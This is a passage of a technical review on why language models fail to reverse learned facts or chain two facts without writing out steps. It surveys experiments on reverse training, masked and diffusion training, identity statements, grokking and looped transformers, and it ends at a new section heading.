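Several changes to training let a language model name Bob's wife after learning that Alice's husband is Bob. They differ in how much the model has to infer. If any training example made the model produce "Alice" when "Bob" was already in its context, training taught the pairing in both directions, and the model only had to recognise it in a new question. Otherwise, the model inferred the reverse direction.

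### Training on reversed text

Golovneva and colleagues train a model on every text twice, once as written and once backwards. Reversed word by word, "Alice's husband is Bob Lee" becomes "Lee Bob is husband Alice's". The model still reads from left to right, so in the backward copy it reaches Bob first and has to predict Alice. Word-by-word reversal also reverses Bob's name. Other versions of the method keep names whole, or cut the text into chunks of random length and reverse the order of the chunks.

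The researchers tested these versions on invented pairs. Training included every pair in the forward direction and half of them in reverse, and the test asked for the other half in reverse. Standard training scored 0%. Word-by-word reversal scored 95.8% when names had two words but 2.0% when they had five. Reversing the text while keeping names whole scored 100% at every name length, as did reversing the order of random chunks if the maximum chunk length was at least the length of a name.

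Models trained on reversed text from Allen-Zhu and Li's invented biographies could answer only the kinds of questions that the text had trained them to answer. When the reversal kept names whole, a model given all the details about a person produced the full name 99.0% of the time, but the last name alone only 0.3% of the time. Word-by-word reversal gave the opposite result, with 99.3% for last names and 0% for full names. Neither kind of reversal let a model name a person from a birth date alone, because the name in a reversed biography comes after all the other details, and the model learns to predict it from them together.

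Reverse training teaches a model the pairing between a name and a description through backward text, and the model can often use that pairing to answer ordinary questions. When Golovneva and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on invented celebrities, reversing random chunks of the text raised accuracy on reversed questions from 0% to 99.0% when the answer was a name, and from 4.0% to 70.0% when it was a description.

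The gains were smaller for real facts. The researchers trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens in both directions and compared it with one trained on two trillion tokens forwards, which took the same amount of computing power. With ten attempts per question, the reverse-trained model named a celebrity from the name of a parent 10.4% of the time, compared with 3.9% for the forward-trained model. On standard benchmarks, the reverse-trained model averaged 47.6% and the forward-trained model 49.4%.

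Reversing text without marking it as reversed can also turn "Alice likes Bob" into "Bob likes Alice". *The Factorization Curse* (Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues, 2024) tested this with chains in which A leads to B and B leads to C. A model that treats the relation as symmetric can't tell whether A or C comes after B. When the reversed text had no markers around it, 44% of the model's answers were wrong in this way. Adding markers cut these errors to zero.

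### Supplying the missing prediction

The probability of a text that mentions both Alice and Bob can be split up in two ways:

p(Alice) × p(Bob | Alice) = p(Bob) × p(Alice | Bob).

Next-token training on texts that put Alice first fits the two factors on the left. In principle, these are enough to answer the reversed question, since one could try every name and see which makes Bob most likely, allowing for how common each name is. But training never makes the network compute p(Alice | Bob) directly. Kitouni and colleagues call the resulting mismatch between the two sides the factorization curse. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* had already attributed failures on reversed facts to next-token prediction in 2023, and suggested that models trained to fill in blanks might avoid them.

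Masked training hides some of the tokens in a text and makes the network predict them from the rest. If it hides Alice and leaves Bob visible, the network gets the missing practice at predicting Alice from Bob. If training hides each token with a fixed probability of 15%, it hides both tokens of a two-token name only 2% of the time, and when it hides just one, the other often makes it easy to guess. If the probability is instead drawn uniformly between 0% and 100% for each text, both tokens are hidden a third of the time. On pairs of two-token names, Kitouni and colleagues got about 20% accuracy in both directions with a fixed probability and 100% in both with a varying one. Next-token training got 100% forwards and 0% backwards.

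Hiding a varying share of the words during training also worked on biographies of 10,000 invented people. The model named 68% of them from their birth dates. Backward accuracy kept rising long after forward accuracy had reached 100%. Kitouni and colleagues think this may be because the useful combination of hidden and visible words rarely comes up.

### What masked training stores

Coda-Forno and colleagues examined which predictions were responsible and what the networks stored. One of their datasets, Simple Reversal, comes from *Latent learning* (Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues, 2025). It has 1,000 items and 20 relations, each with an inverse, which makes 40,000 statements. Training leaves out only the reversals of 200 facts, so a network gets an average of 990 two-way examples for each relation. Next-token training still scores close to 0% on the 200 missing reversals. Lampinen and colleagues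 found that such a network could reverse a fact given in the prompt, so it had learned how the relations correspond.

Coda-Forno and colleagues compared next-token training with two kinds of masking. One is ordinary masked training, in which the network can use words on both sides of a gap. The other keeps a left-to-right model but puts a copy of the fact with words hidden before the complete fact. The model then has Bob in view when it predicts Alice in the complete version. Besides Simple Reversal, they used made-up comparisons such as "femp are more dangerous than glon" and Berglund and colleagues' invented celebrities. These are the scores on held-out reversals:

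| Dataset | Masked training | Left-to-right with a masked copy | First item never hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Reversal | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Made-up comparisons | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Invented celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

For the last column, the researchers still hid the relation and the second item, but never the item that the reversed question asks for. Accuracy fell to zero on all three datasets, even though training included many other facts in both directions. The network therefore has to practise predicting the item asked for, such as Alice, because seeing words on both sides of a gap is not enough.

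That practice isn't always enough either. On Simple Reversal, hiding the first item was enough, or nearly enough, for the left-to-right model. Ordinary masked training succeeded reliably only when it hid both items, either at different times or together. The gap between the two kinds of masking on the other datasets is harder to interpret because the masked model was BERT-Large (340 million parameters) and the left-to-right model was Gemma 3 (4 billion).

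A network that passes these tests might store a single fact that it can retrieve in either direction, or it might store "Alice to Bob" and "Bob to Alice" separately. Coda-Forno and colleagues recorded the network's internal activity just before it answered the forward and reversed questions, and found that the two patterns were far apart. In the left-to-right model, the patterns for facts that shared a first item were closer together than the patterns for a fact and its reverse.

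The patterns for a fact and its reverse could be far apart but still related in a regular way, such as by the same shift for every fact. To test this, the researchers subtracted each reverse pattern from its forward pattern and trained a linear classifier to distinguish these differences from those between unrelated or loosely related facts. For the left-to-right model, the classifier couldn't tell a fact and its reverse from two unrelated facts. For the masked model, it confused reversals mainly with pairs of facts that shared a first item.

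Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that both networks probably store two entries for each fact, but acknowledge that a linear classifier would miss a more complicated connection. The two patterns should also be some distance apart whatever the network stores, because one has to produce "Bob" and the other "Alice". The evidence that reversal fails without the right prediction target is much stronger than the evidence for two entries.

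### From a gap at the start to a gap at the end

Masked training on "Alice's husband is Bob" teaches the network to fill in "Alice" before "Bob", but answering "Bob's wife is…" requires it to produce "Alice" after "Bob". Jeon and colleagues point out that the training objective doesn't explain why learning the first should help with the second.

Their answer comes from a one-layer masked diffusion model. Models of this kind generate text by filling in hidden words in any order, and their training hides a varying share of the words. In the one-layer version, Bob's contribution to the score for Alice is

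α × Y(Alice, Bob).

Y(Alice, Bob) stores how strongly Bob suggests Alice, and α is the attention weight on Bob when the model fills a gap. Position affects only α. Training the model to fill a gap before Bob with Alice increases Y(Alice, Bob), and the model uses the same number to fill a gap after Bob. Next-token training on the same sentence increases Y(Bob, Alice) instead, which doesn't help the model answer the reversed question.

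This fits with Y(Alice, Bob) and Y(Bob, Alice) being separate numbers, since masked training on one sentence can increase both. The two positions share the entry from Bob to Alice rather than a single two-way fact.

The theory also predicts that the way a network encodes position affects how well it handles reversed order. Jeon and colleagues trained one-layer networks on pairs of letters that always came in the same order, with eight filler symbols, and then tested them on the reverse order. Adding a position vector to each token, which mixes position into what the network stores, gave 11.5% accuracy. Rotary encoding, which most current language models use, affects only attention and gave 43.1%. ALiBi, which just adds a constant to the attention score for each distance, gave 99.8%. A comparable next-token network scored 0%.

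They also fine-tuned much larger models on parent–child facts in one direction. The diffusion models LLaDA and Dream correctly answered between 44% and 54% of the reversed questions. Three next-token models from the Llama and Qwen families correctly answered between 0.5% and 16%.

By the check above, masked and diffusion training teach the pairing, because they make the network produce "Alice" when "Bob" is in the input. The network must still learn that the pairing also answers a question worded differently. Jeon and colleagues explain how the network can reuse the entry, but not how it learns that "wife" is the inverse of "husband". Their letter pairs contain no relation words, so a network that wrongly reversed "likes" would do just as well on them.

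### Identity statements

Ma and colleagues add training statements that link each person only to themselves, such as "The name of Alice is Alice". They call this an identity bridge, a technique other researchers had introduced for two-hop questions. The statements contain no information about who is married to whom, and no training example requires the model to produce "Alice" from a prompt that mentions her spouse, Bob, so any success on reversed questions must come from inference.

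Suppose there are two couples, Alice and Bob, and Carol and Dan, and training names only the husbands. In Ma and colleagues' one-layer transformer, the score for each possible answer is a contribution from the person in the question plus a contribution from the relation. The relation can favour wives over husbands as a group, but it treats Alice and Carol alike. Choosing between them depends on four numbers:

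| Answer | Question about a wife | Question about a husband |
|---|---|---|
| A wife | f: favours herself over the other wife | g: favours his own wife over the other |
| A husband | l: favours her own husband over the other | m: favours himself over the other |

Learning the husbands requires l to be at least 1 (the value 1 just sets the scale). The identity statements require f and m to be at least 1 too. No training statement constrains g, which determines whether the network can pick out Bob's wife.

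Gradient descent settles the matter through its preference for small weights. Under Ma and colleagues' assumptions, long training leads to the solution with the smallest nuclear norm, a measure of a matrix's size that is low when its rows are multiples of one another. For the four numbers, this measure is

√(f² + g² + l² + m² + 2|fm − gl|).

After training on husbands alone, l is 1 and f and m are 0, so the expression simplifies to 1 + |g|, which is smallest when g is 0. The network then gives Alice and Carol equal scores when asked for Bob's wife. Ma and colleagues prove that this happens whenever there are two or more couples.

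With the identity statements, f, l and m can all be 1. The measure is then √5 (about 2.24) if g is 0, but only 2 if g is 1, because the two rows become identical. The measure is now lower when the network scores Bob's own wife above the alternatives than when it scores them all equally. The other weights also count towards the total, so the value of g that minimises it need not be 1, but Ma and colleagues prove that this value is always above zero.

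The proof also depends on an assumption that gives the network the meaning of "wife of". Ma and colleagues set the vector for "wife of" to the negative of the vector for "husband of", much as TransE can do for inverse relations. Training on husbands makes "husband of" raise the scores of all the husbands, so its negative raises the scores of the wives. When the question is about Bob's wife, one set of weights that fits all the training statements gives Alice a score of 1, Carol and Bob 0, and Dan −1. Without the contribution from "wife of", Bob himself would score highest, because the identity statements train the network to answer "Bob" with "Bob".

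Ma and colleagues defend the assumption by pointing to word vectors, in which relations often correspond to consistent directions. It is a reasonable guess for a model already trained on a lot of text. But because of this assumption, the theorem explains how a network could infer who Bob's wife is, but not how it could learn that the two relations are inverses.

### Identity statements in a real language model

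Ma and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2, a language model with a billion parameters, on 100 randomly matched couples. Adding plain statements such as "The name of Alice is Alice" never produced correct reversals. Accuracy on reversed questions rose from zero to about 50% only after they reworded the statement as "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" and repeated each forward fact six times. They got a similar result for parents and children.

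The rewording comes from research on out-of-context reasoning, in which a model combines separate training facts without having them in the prompt. Huang and colleagues studied it in 2025 using facts that tend to go together. If training states that Ken lives in Japan and speaks Japanese, and that Mia lives in Japan, a model may infer that Mia speaks Japanese. Ma and colleagues show that in their one-layer model, reversal with identity statements is mathematically the same problem. "Alice's husband" plays the part of Ken and "Bob" plays the part of Mia:

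- The name of Alice's husband is Bob.
- The wife of Alice's husband is Alice.
- The name of Bob is Bob.

"Alice's husband" and "Bob" share a name, so the model applies the other fact about Alice's husband to Bob and infers that Bob's wife is Alice. This inference is sound as long as the name refers to only one person, whereas the inference about Mia is only a guess, since not everyone in Japan speaks Japanese.

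These statements help the model more than the plain ones because they say that the wife of someone's husband is that same person. They still never show the model Bob when the answer is Alice, so its 50% accuracy comes from inference about the couples. Guessing among the 100 couples would get about 1%.

The result is fragile, however. The model first learned to copy the name in the question, answering that Bob's wife is Bob, and never completely stopped doing this. Accuracy was nearly 100% when names were single-token numbers, but only 10% when they were three tokens long. Accuracy also depended on weight decay, a training setting that penalises large weights. It was 12% with weight decay at 0.15 and 55% at 0.30, the value the researchers chose for their main experiments.

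### One concept in two roles

As Grosse and colleagues suggested, a language model represents a name in its lower layers when reading it and in its upper layers when about to produce it. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, suggest that the reversal curse arises because the network doesn't connect these two representations. They relate this to the binding problem in neuroscience, the question of how a brain combines scattered information about one thing.

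To test the idea, they first replaced names with a single learned vector for each person and relation. The training data included six pairs of inverse relations, with every fact given in both directions for one group of people and in only one direction for another. Standard transformers trained to predict the second person in each fact did well on the missing directions, with mean reciprocal ranks between 0.81 and 0.975, where 1 is perfect. These scores somewhat overstate performance because they are the best test results from a very long training run. Even so, earlier next-token networks had repeatedly failed at this kind of inference.

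Wang and Sun then gave each person a two-token name, like a first name and a surname, with each token shared by ten people. Accuracy fell to 0.0%, regardless of the network's depth.

One remedy is to predict concepts instead of words. The lower layers turn each name into a vector, and the upper layers predict the vector of the answer. Training pulls this prediction towards the right person's vector and away from other people's. The approach is a version of Yann LeCun's joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). The mean reciprocal rank rose to 0.864 with one lower and one upper layer, but was only 0.230 with three lower and 18 upper layers.

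Wang and Sun attribute the drop to a second problem, which they call entanglement. Suppose two people have similar names that activate many of the same units. If each activation pattern has length 1 and their overlap (the dot product) is 0.5, a training step on both people moves each person's vector by the full correction for that person plus half the correction for the other. Adding layers increases this interference. Having more people share each name token also hurt performance badly.

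A memory layer helped a great deal when it replaced the part of the network that reads names. In such a layer, only a few of a very large number of units respond to each name. An ordinary module of almost the same size did much worse, so extra capacity doesn't explain the improvement. Adding a memory layer to a standard next-token transformer didn't help, which suggests that the mismatch between the two roles is the more basic obstacle.

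The same design can make simple deductions while it learns. If the training data include the facts that X is 5, Y is 3 and X plus Y equals Z, the network has to turn "8 is the value of Z" into "the value of Z is 8". Wang and Sun's network reached a mean reciprocal rank of 0.718 on such problems, while standard transformers failed.

In these experiments the network infers the reverse. It learns that two relations are inverses from people whose facts appear in both directions, then applies this to people whose facts appear in only one. But Wang and Sun acknowledge that they had to build in much of what makes this possible. They told the network where each concept was in the text, and their memory layer relies on every name standing for a different person. If Bob also appeared in the training text as Robert, the network would treat Bob and Robert as two people.

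## Chaining two facts in small transformers

Naming Bob's wife requires reversing one fact, whereas answering "Where was Ann's mother born?" requires combining two. Each of those two facts is used in the direction in which it appears in the training data, so the reversal curse doesn't arise. A network that has learned that Ann's mother is Beth and that Beth was born in Cork might still fail, because it has to identify Beth, the bridge entity, before it can look up her birthplace. In the experiments below, it has to do this by latent reasoning, without first writing "Beth".

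### An invented world of 40,000 facts

As in some of the reversal experiments, researchers train small transformers from scratch on invented facts, so they know every fact and question in the training data.

Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, built a synthetic dataset that many later studies copy. It has 2,000 entities and 200 relations, each represented by one token. Every entity has 20 of the relations, each linking it to a random entity, which makes 40,000 facts such as "Ann, mother, Beth". Because the links are random, a network can't use other facts about Ann to guess where her mother was born. Each fact can be followed by any of the 20 facts about the entity it leads to, which gives 800,000 two-hop questions such as "Ann, mother, born in".

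The researchers trained the network on 40,000 individual facts and on two-hop questions, each of which chained two facts. They built these questions from only 38,000 of the facts (95%), so the other 2,000 appeared in training only on their own. One test used new two-hop questions built from the same 38,000 facts. A harder test used questions that chained two of the other 2,000. A network should be able to answer these if it has learned to chain any two facts from its training.

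### Generalising long after memorising

In the main experiment, an eight-layer transformer learned from 273,600 two-hop questions, or 7.2 for each of the 38,000 facts. After about 14,000 training steps it answered more than 99% of its training questions correctly, but had never scored above 9.2% on the first test. Accuracy on that test then climbed to almost 100% over about 50 times as many steps. This delayed generalisation is called grokking. On the harder test, accuracy was still zero after two million steps.

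Wang and colleagues used two methods to examine the network's internal activity. The logit lens decodes the activity at a middle layer as if it were the final output, which shows the token it most resembles. Causal tracing replaces the activity at one point with activity from a different question, to see whether the answer changes. When grokking began, the layer 5 activity at the word "mother" already resembled "Beth", but swapping it hardly affected the answer, so the network was probably recalling a stored answer to the whole question. During grokking, the same swap came to affect the answer much more.

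Wang and colleagues suggest that a network changes its method, even when it already gets its training questions right, because chaining lets it store less. Memorising takes 311,600 entries, one for each of the 38,000 facts and 273,600 answers, while chaining takes at most two copies of each fact, or 76,000 entries. Weight decay favours the method that stores less, and increasing it made grokking faster.

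The same count explains why the ratio of two-hop questions to single facts matters. More questions mean more answers to memorise, but they hardly change how much the network must store to chain facts. With 18 questions per fact, the network reached 96.7% on new questions before it had finished fitting its training data, although at that ratio the training data covered about 95% of the possible questions. Making the world larger at a fixed ratio didn't change how far generalisation lagged behind memorisation. Earlier researchers had proposed that grokking depends on a critical amount of data, but this result suggests that the mix of data matters more.

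### One question, layer by layer

The network reads "Ann", "mother" and "born in", and at each word it can use only the words up to that point. By layer 5, it has identified Ann's mother as Beth, but the activity at "born in" still represents only the relation. The layers above combine Beth with "born in" to produce Cork, so they must store the fact that Beth was born in Cork.

If a network learns Beth's birthplace only as a stand-alone fact, it stores the fact only in the lower layers, where the second step, which happens in the upper layers, can't reach it. When the input is "Beth, born in", the lower layers can retrieve Cork by themselves, and the upper layers only have to pass it on. The upper layers learn Beth's birthplace when a training question requires them to look it up, such as where Carl's sister was born, if Beth is Carl's sister. The network then stores the fact twice, once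 in the lower layers and once in the upper ones.

### Comparisons need only one copy

Wang and colleagues also trained the network to compare entities, as in "Is Ann younger than Ben?". The data for this task covered 1,000 entities with 20 attributes each, and they left 10% of the attribute values out of all training comparisons. The network again generalised only after long training, but this time it also succeeded on the held-out values, which it had learned only as stand-alone facts.

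Comparing two ages also combines two facts, but the network can look up both at the same time. The lower layers retrieve Ann's age at the word "Ann" and Ben's age at the word "Ben", and the upper layers compare them, so the network needs only one copy of each age.

In a harder version, the training data omitted some people's ages but compared those people with others whose ages it included. Suppose Dana is younger than Ed, who is 30, and Gus is older than Fay, who is 40. Then Dana must be younger than Gus. The network answered 99.3% of such questions correctly, compared with 33.3% for guessing. It had also worked out most of the missing ages, though no training example asked for them. This is transitive inference in the weights, and the network did so by giving each person a position on a scale, like the rank learners in the ordered-list experiments. It had more help than those learners because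 the training data included most people's positions.

Hwang and Park (2026), in *Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks*, argue that such regularities drive grokking. They use "symmetry" for any rule that links the answers to different questions, including transitivity for comparisons and x + y = y + x for addition. In their account, a network first memorises its training data, then comes to obey the rule, and finally arranges its embeddings in a simple shape, such as a circle for arithmetic that wraps around like a clock. They measured how far a network's predictions broke the rule in 20 runs for each task. Once this measure fell below a threshold that differed between tasks, the network reliably answered every test question correctly.

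Part of that result is true by definition, since a network that gets every comparison right must obey transitivity. Hwang and Park provide better evidence, because their networks generalised sooner when encouraged to respect the symmetries. They also found that a small network learned modular addition without weight decay, so generalisation doesn't require an explicit penalty on large weights. The storage argument could still hold, because gradient descent can favour economical solutions by itself. But symmetry can't explain the two-hop results in a random world, where no rule ties Beth's birthplace to anyone else's and the network has to look it up.

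### Which of the two facts causes the failure?

The harder composition test used stand-alone facts for both steps, so it couldn't show which step failed. Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, separated the steps by testing all four combinations. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, repeated the test with 2,000 entities and the same training ratio of 7.2. They label a fact I if it appeared in trained two-hop questions and O if it appeared only by itself:

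| Type | First fact | Second fact | Ordinary network | Looped network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| II | chained in training | chained in training | reaches 100% | 100% |
| OI | stand-alone | chained in training | improves late in training | 97% |
| IO | chained in training | stand-alone | near chance | 97% |
| OO | stand-alone | stand-alone | near chance | 84% |

The next subsection explains the looped network. The ordinary network failed on IO and OO questions even though it had learned all the single facts. This is what we would expect if the network needs a second copy of a fact to use it in the second step. A stand-alone fact can serve as the first step, which takes place in the lower layers, but not as the second.

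Ye and colleagues tested the role of the second step more precisely by removing certain facts from the second position in all the training questions while letting them appear in the first. The network then failed on new questions that needed those facts second. In another run, they left out the single facts and trained only on two-hop questions, and the network still learned to answer new combinations, though it took longer. Teaching the facts singly is therefore not enough for chaining, nor is it strictly necessary.

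Zhang and colleagues also examined what the upper layers receive. In the question about Ann's mother, they replaced the network's activity for Beth with its activity for Beth from another fact, such as "Carl, sister, Beth". If the answer is still Cork, both facts lead to a version of Beth that the upper layers can use. Early in training, the swap usually made the answer wrong. Swaps from chained facts began to work as accuracy on II questions rose, and swaps from stand-alone facts began to work later, as accuracy on OI questions rose.

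These swaps are better evidence than decoding alone. Ye and colleagues could already use the logit lens to read the bridge from 92.1% of chained facts during the memorising stage, when their network could not yet answer new two-hop questions. A researcher may therefore be able to read "Beth" in the activity before the later layers can use it.

To find out what the upper layers did for single facts, Zhang and colleagues tried to predict the final layer's activity from layer 5 with a linear formula. The formula worked almost perfectly for single facts, as one would expect if the upper layers merely passed the answer on, but much less well for two-hop questions.

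They then trained only the upper layers on the stand-alone facts, using the network's internal activity for "Beth" and "born in" as the input. This training included no two-hop questions, yet it substantially improved accuracy on both IO and OO questions. This is the most direct evidence that the network had failed because its upper layers lacked the facts.

A similar limit appears when the facts are in English sentences. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2 models on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a friend and an enemy. For one group, the text also included sentences that combined two facts, such as the birthday of someone's friend. Across nine formats for this extra text, the models' accuracy at combining two facts was at most 76% for people in this group and never exceeded 2% for the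 others.

In the format that gave 76%, the network answered 82% of single-fact questions about the other group. If its errors were independent, it knew both facts about 67% of the time, so not knowing the facts can't explain the 2%. The 76% is harder to interpret because the extra text may have stated some of the answers. Karmim and colleagues suspect that the network learned associations about particular people from that text instead of a general way to chain facts. Extra sentences that always named the bridge didn't help either group.

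### Running the same layers twice

If the second step fails because the upper layers lack a fact, one remedy is to use the lower layers again. A looped transformer does this by passing its input through the same layers two or more times. In the example, the first pass turns "Ann, mother" into Beth. The second pass combines Beth with "born in", and because it uses the same layers that learned "Beth, born in, Cork", it can produce Cork without a second copy of the fact.

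Wang and colleagues' network slowly learned to chain stand-alone facts when they made its top four layers share weights with the bottom four. In *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026) ran a four-layer block one, two, four or eight times. The network failed to chain stand-alone facts with one pass, but learned to after about 7,000 rounds through the training data with two passes and about 2,000 with four. An ordinary eight-layer network, which does as much computation as two passes through four layers, never learned to. The looped networks began to chain stand-alone facts only once they were nearly perfect on new questions about chained facts.

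Looping may help even more with longer chains. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (Yao, Du and colleagues, 2025) found that the number of layers ordinary networks need grows in proportion to the number of steps, and the training data they need grows exponentially. Kohli and colleagues' looped networks could answer questions with more steps than any in training if they ran more passes, although too many passes made the answers worse.

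Sharing layers doesn't guarantee that the second pass can use what the first produces. In *DiscoLoop*, Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026) used two separate worlds, each with 500 entities and 5,000 facts, and the same 50 relations in both. Training included every fact from both worlds, but its 10,000 two-hop questions came only from the first, so no entity in the second world served as a bridge during training. This is stricter than Wang and colleagues' test, in which a stand-alone fact could involve entities that training had used as bridges elsewhere. A looped network correctly answered 71.1% of new questions about the first world and 8.3% of those about the second.

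The network had nevertheless found the bridge entity, to which the logit lens gave a probability of almost exactly 1 after the first pass in both worlds. But the activity did not closely resemble that entity's embedding, which is what the layers receive when they learn single facts. The cosine similarity between the two (1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for unrelated ones) was only 0.27 in the second world, compared with 0.68 in Zhang and colleagues' more successful looped network.

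Fu and colleagues tested this explanation without retraining the network. Between the two passes, they decoded the bridge and replaced about half of the activity at that position with the decoded entity's embedding. Accuracy rose to nearly 100% in both worlds, so the network could already perform the second step when the bridge was in a familiar form. Their DiscoLoop architecture includes this correction. After each pass, it decodes the activity at every position and adds the resulting embedding. They report nearly perfect scores in both worlds.

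Even a looped network that has learned to chain facts may not be able to use a new fact straight away. In *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) taught 2,000 new facts to networks with shared layers that had already grokked the task. The networks could immediately use a new fact as the first step of a chain. When the new fact was the second step, they found the bridge entity but not the answer. More training or more two-hop examples could fix this, but a network that had learned a general rule for chaining facts would need neither.

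He and colleagues also added training questions that used each stand-alone fact in both positions. The network developed the same internal route in 300,000 steps instead of about a million. When the added questions used these facts only in the second position, the accuracy curve still looked like grokking, but the researchers could no longer decode a bridge behind the network's right answers. The network also later failed to combine new facts with old ones, so late generalisation alone doesn't show that a network has learned to chain facts.

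### Training on every word

Most of these experiments trained the network to predict only the answer. Language models learn to predict every token, and Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, tested whether that changes the results. They rewrote Fu and colleagues' two-world task as short sentences such as "Ann's mother's birthplace is Cork", with the same 10,000 single facts and 10,000 two-hop examples. Three existing designs (an ordinary eight-layer transformer, a looped one and DiscoLoop) correctly answered at most 1.2% of questions about the second world under either kind of training.

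DiscoLoop's failure contradicts Fu and colleagues' result. Zhang and Chen found that DiscoLoop was taking a shortcut. It adds decoded predictions at every position, including the answer position, so the second pass can copy a guess from the first. The network memorised its training answers in the first pass and never needed the bridge. When Zhang and Chen removed the addition at the answer position and used Fu and colleagues' original format, two runs reached 97% and 100% on the second world. Fu and colleagues didn't report all their training settings, and it is unclear how their networks avoided the shortcut.

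Zhang and Chen then designed a family of looped networks called Baton. After the first pass, a Baton network writes the decoded bridge as an embedding into a separate slot, which later positions can read during the second pass. In two versions, Baton-H and Baton-Q₀, the answer position can't read its own first guess. Trained only on answers, both versions reached almost 100% accuracy on the second world and stayed there. A third version, Baton-Q, could copy its first guess on single facts. Its accuracy peaked at 85%, then fell to 29%.

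Training on every token gave very different results, and Baton-H's accuracy stayed at zero. The model computes the bridge, Beth, at the second "'s" in "Ann's mother's birthplace", but next-token training also requires it to predict "birthplace" there, so the same activity would have to represent both. When Zhang and Chen removed that one prediction from the training, accuracy peaked at 93% but later fell to 6%.

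Baton-Q₀ avoids the conflict by working out the bridge in a separate stream of activity that doesn't have to predict a word. Its accuracy rose to an average peak of 78% and then fell to 49%, with individual runs ending between 14% and 86%. The decline came from the second lookup. The networks still answered all single-fact questions about the second world correctly and nearly always found the bridge.

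One possible cause is that the network has to predict words that the context doesn't determine. After "Ann's mother's", any of Beth's ten relations could come next, but the training data contain only about two of them, and the network can lower its error by memorising which two. Zhang and Chen replaced these targets with equal probabilities for all ten relations and made similar changes at the other unpredictable words. Average peak accuracy rose to 93%, but accuracy still fell to 58% by the end of training. It stayed at 99% only when they also removed the prediction of the second relation. With ordinary targets, removing that prediction raised final accuracy only from 49% to 61%. Nobody yet knows how these predictions damage the second lookup.

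The low ratio of two-hop examples to single facts might explain why the simpler looped network failed. Zhang and Chen used two examples for each fact in the first world, whereas Kohli and colleagues used about 7.2 for each chained fact, and Wang and colleagues used 12.6 in their experiment with shared layers. Doubling the ratio to four raised the looped network's accuracy on new questions about the first world from 20% to 100% when it trained only on answers. On the second world, neither the looped nor the ordinary network exceeded 7.2% in any run. A still higher ratio might work, but the earlier successes also came from worlds in which stand-alone facts shared entities with chained ones. When Baton-Q₀ trained on every token, the higher ratio didn't prevent the decline, and the average final accuracy over four runs was 29%, compared with 52% at the lower ratio.

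## Chaining two facts in large language models

Researchers know what data the small transformers were trained on, but they do not know most of the text used to train a large language model. When a large model answers a two-hop question correctly, it may have chained two facts or memorized the answer.

### Right answers without chaining

*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) gives the example "Who is the spouse of the performer of Imagine?" A model can identify the performer, John Lennon, and then recall that he married Yoko Ono. But plenty of text about the song also mentions Ono, so a model might link the song to her directly without identifying Lennon. A model can also guess correctly, since "the United States" is often the right answer when a question asks for a country.

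A model's failure to combine two facts is easier to interpret when it can recall each fact separately. Ofir Press and colleagues measured how often models answer two single questions correctly but get the question that combines them wrong. They called this rate the compositionality gap and found that it was large in several models.

To make successes equally informative, a shortcut-free test leaves out questions whose first item and answer may have appeared together in the training text, and those a model can guess from part of the wording. On the remaining questions, the best models of 2024 chained facts they knew in about 80% of cases when the bridge entity was a country, but in only about 5% when it was a year.

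The filter can't be perfect, because searching all of a model's training data is very hard. Balesni and colleagues ran a looser version on 19 models, using questions about real people, companies and places. They dropped questions that a model could still answer after they removed the first item or the first relation, and counted only those for which it could supply both facts. The models did much better with chain of thought than without it, though the gap seemed smaller in larger models. But some of the right answers could have come from memory, so the researchers turned to invented facts.

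### Two invented facts

The researchers made up 693 small sets of facts, such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing", where Showing is a city. For 450 of the sets, the training data included the two single facts and the two-hop question "In which city was Russ's spouse born?", answered both directly and with the steps written out. For the other 243, it included only the single facts. Each question came in 30 wordings. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o on this data, then asked the two-hop questions about the 243 sets.

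All four models recalled the single facts, and they answered the new two-hop questions well when they could first write the intermediate answer, such as "Hay". When they had to answer immediately, they did no better than chance. The researchers could also compare probabilities for Llama and Qwen, as Berglund and colleagues had done for reversed facts. The right answers were no more probable than answers shuffled between questions.

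The experiments on small transformers make this less surprising. Neither fact in a test question had appeared in a two-hop training question, and Zhang and colleagues' ordinary network stayed near chance on such combinations. The training data also contained only one two-hop question for every two facts in the 450 sets, whereas the small networks that learned to chain often had seven or more such questions per fact and trained for far longer. Balesni and colleagues acknowledge that their ratio may have been too low to encourage chaining.

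They also tried to make chaining easier. They trained the first facts into Llama's lower layers and the second facts into higher ones, so that the facts were stored in the right order for chaining. Accuracy stayed at chance level. Storage order couldn't have been the whole problem anyway, because facts stored in random layers would be in the right order about half the time, which should have given an accuracy of around 50%. The researchers also trained the tenth of Llama's 32 layers to represent the bridge at the end of phrases such as "Russ's spouse". The model learned to do this for its training questions but not for new ones.

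Putting the two facts in the same training document did help. Llama then answered some of the two-hop questions without writing out steps, even when the researchers inserted details about the couple's height and hobbies between the facts. Adding facts about three other couples lowered its accuracy, and adding facts about ten lowered it to chance, although Llama still gave the right answers somewhat higher probability than random ones.

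Balesni and colleagues count this as latent two-hop reasoning, but their explanation suggests a simpler process, in which next-token training can link Russ directly to Showing when "Showing" follows "Russ" in one document. This would be the same shortcut that makes results on real facts hard to interpret. Llama also succeeded when both facts were in its prompt, mixed with facts about ten other couples. That is better evidence of two-hop reasoning, because no training had linked those two names.

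### One invented fact and one real one

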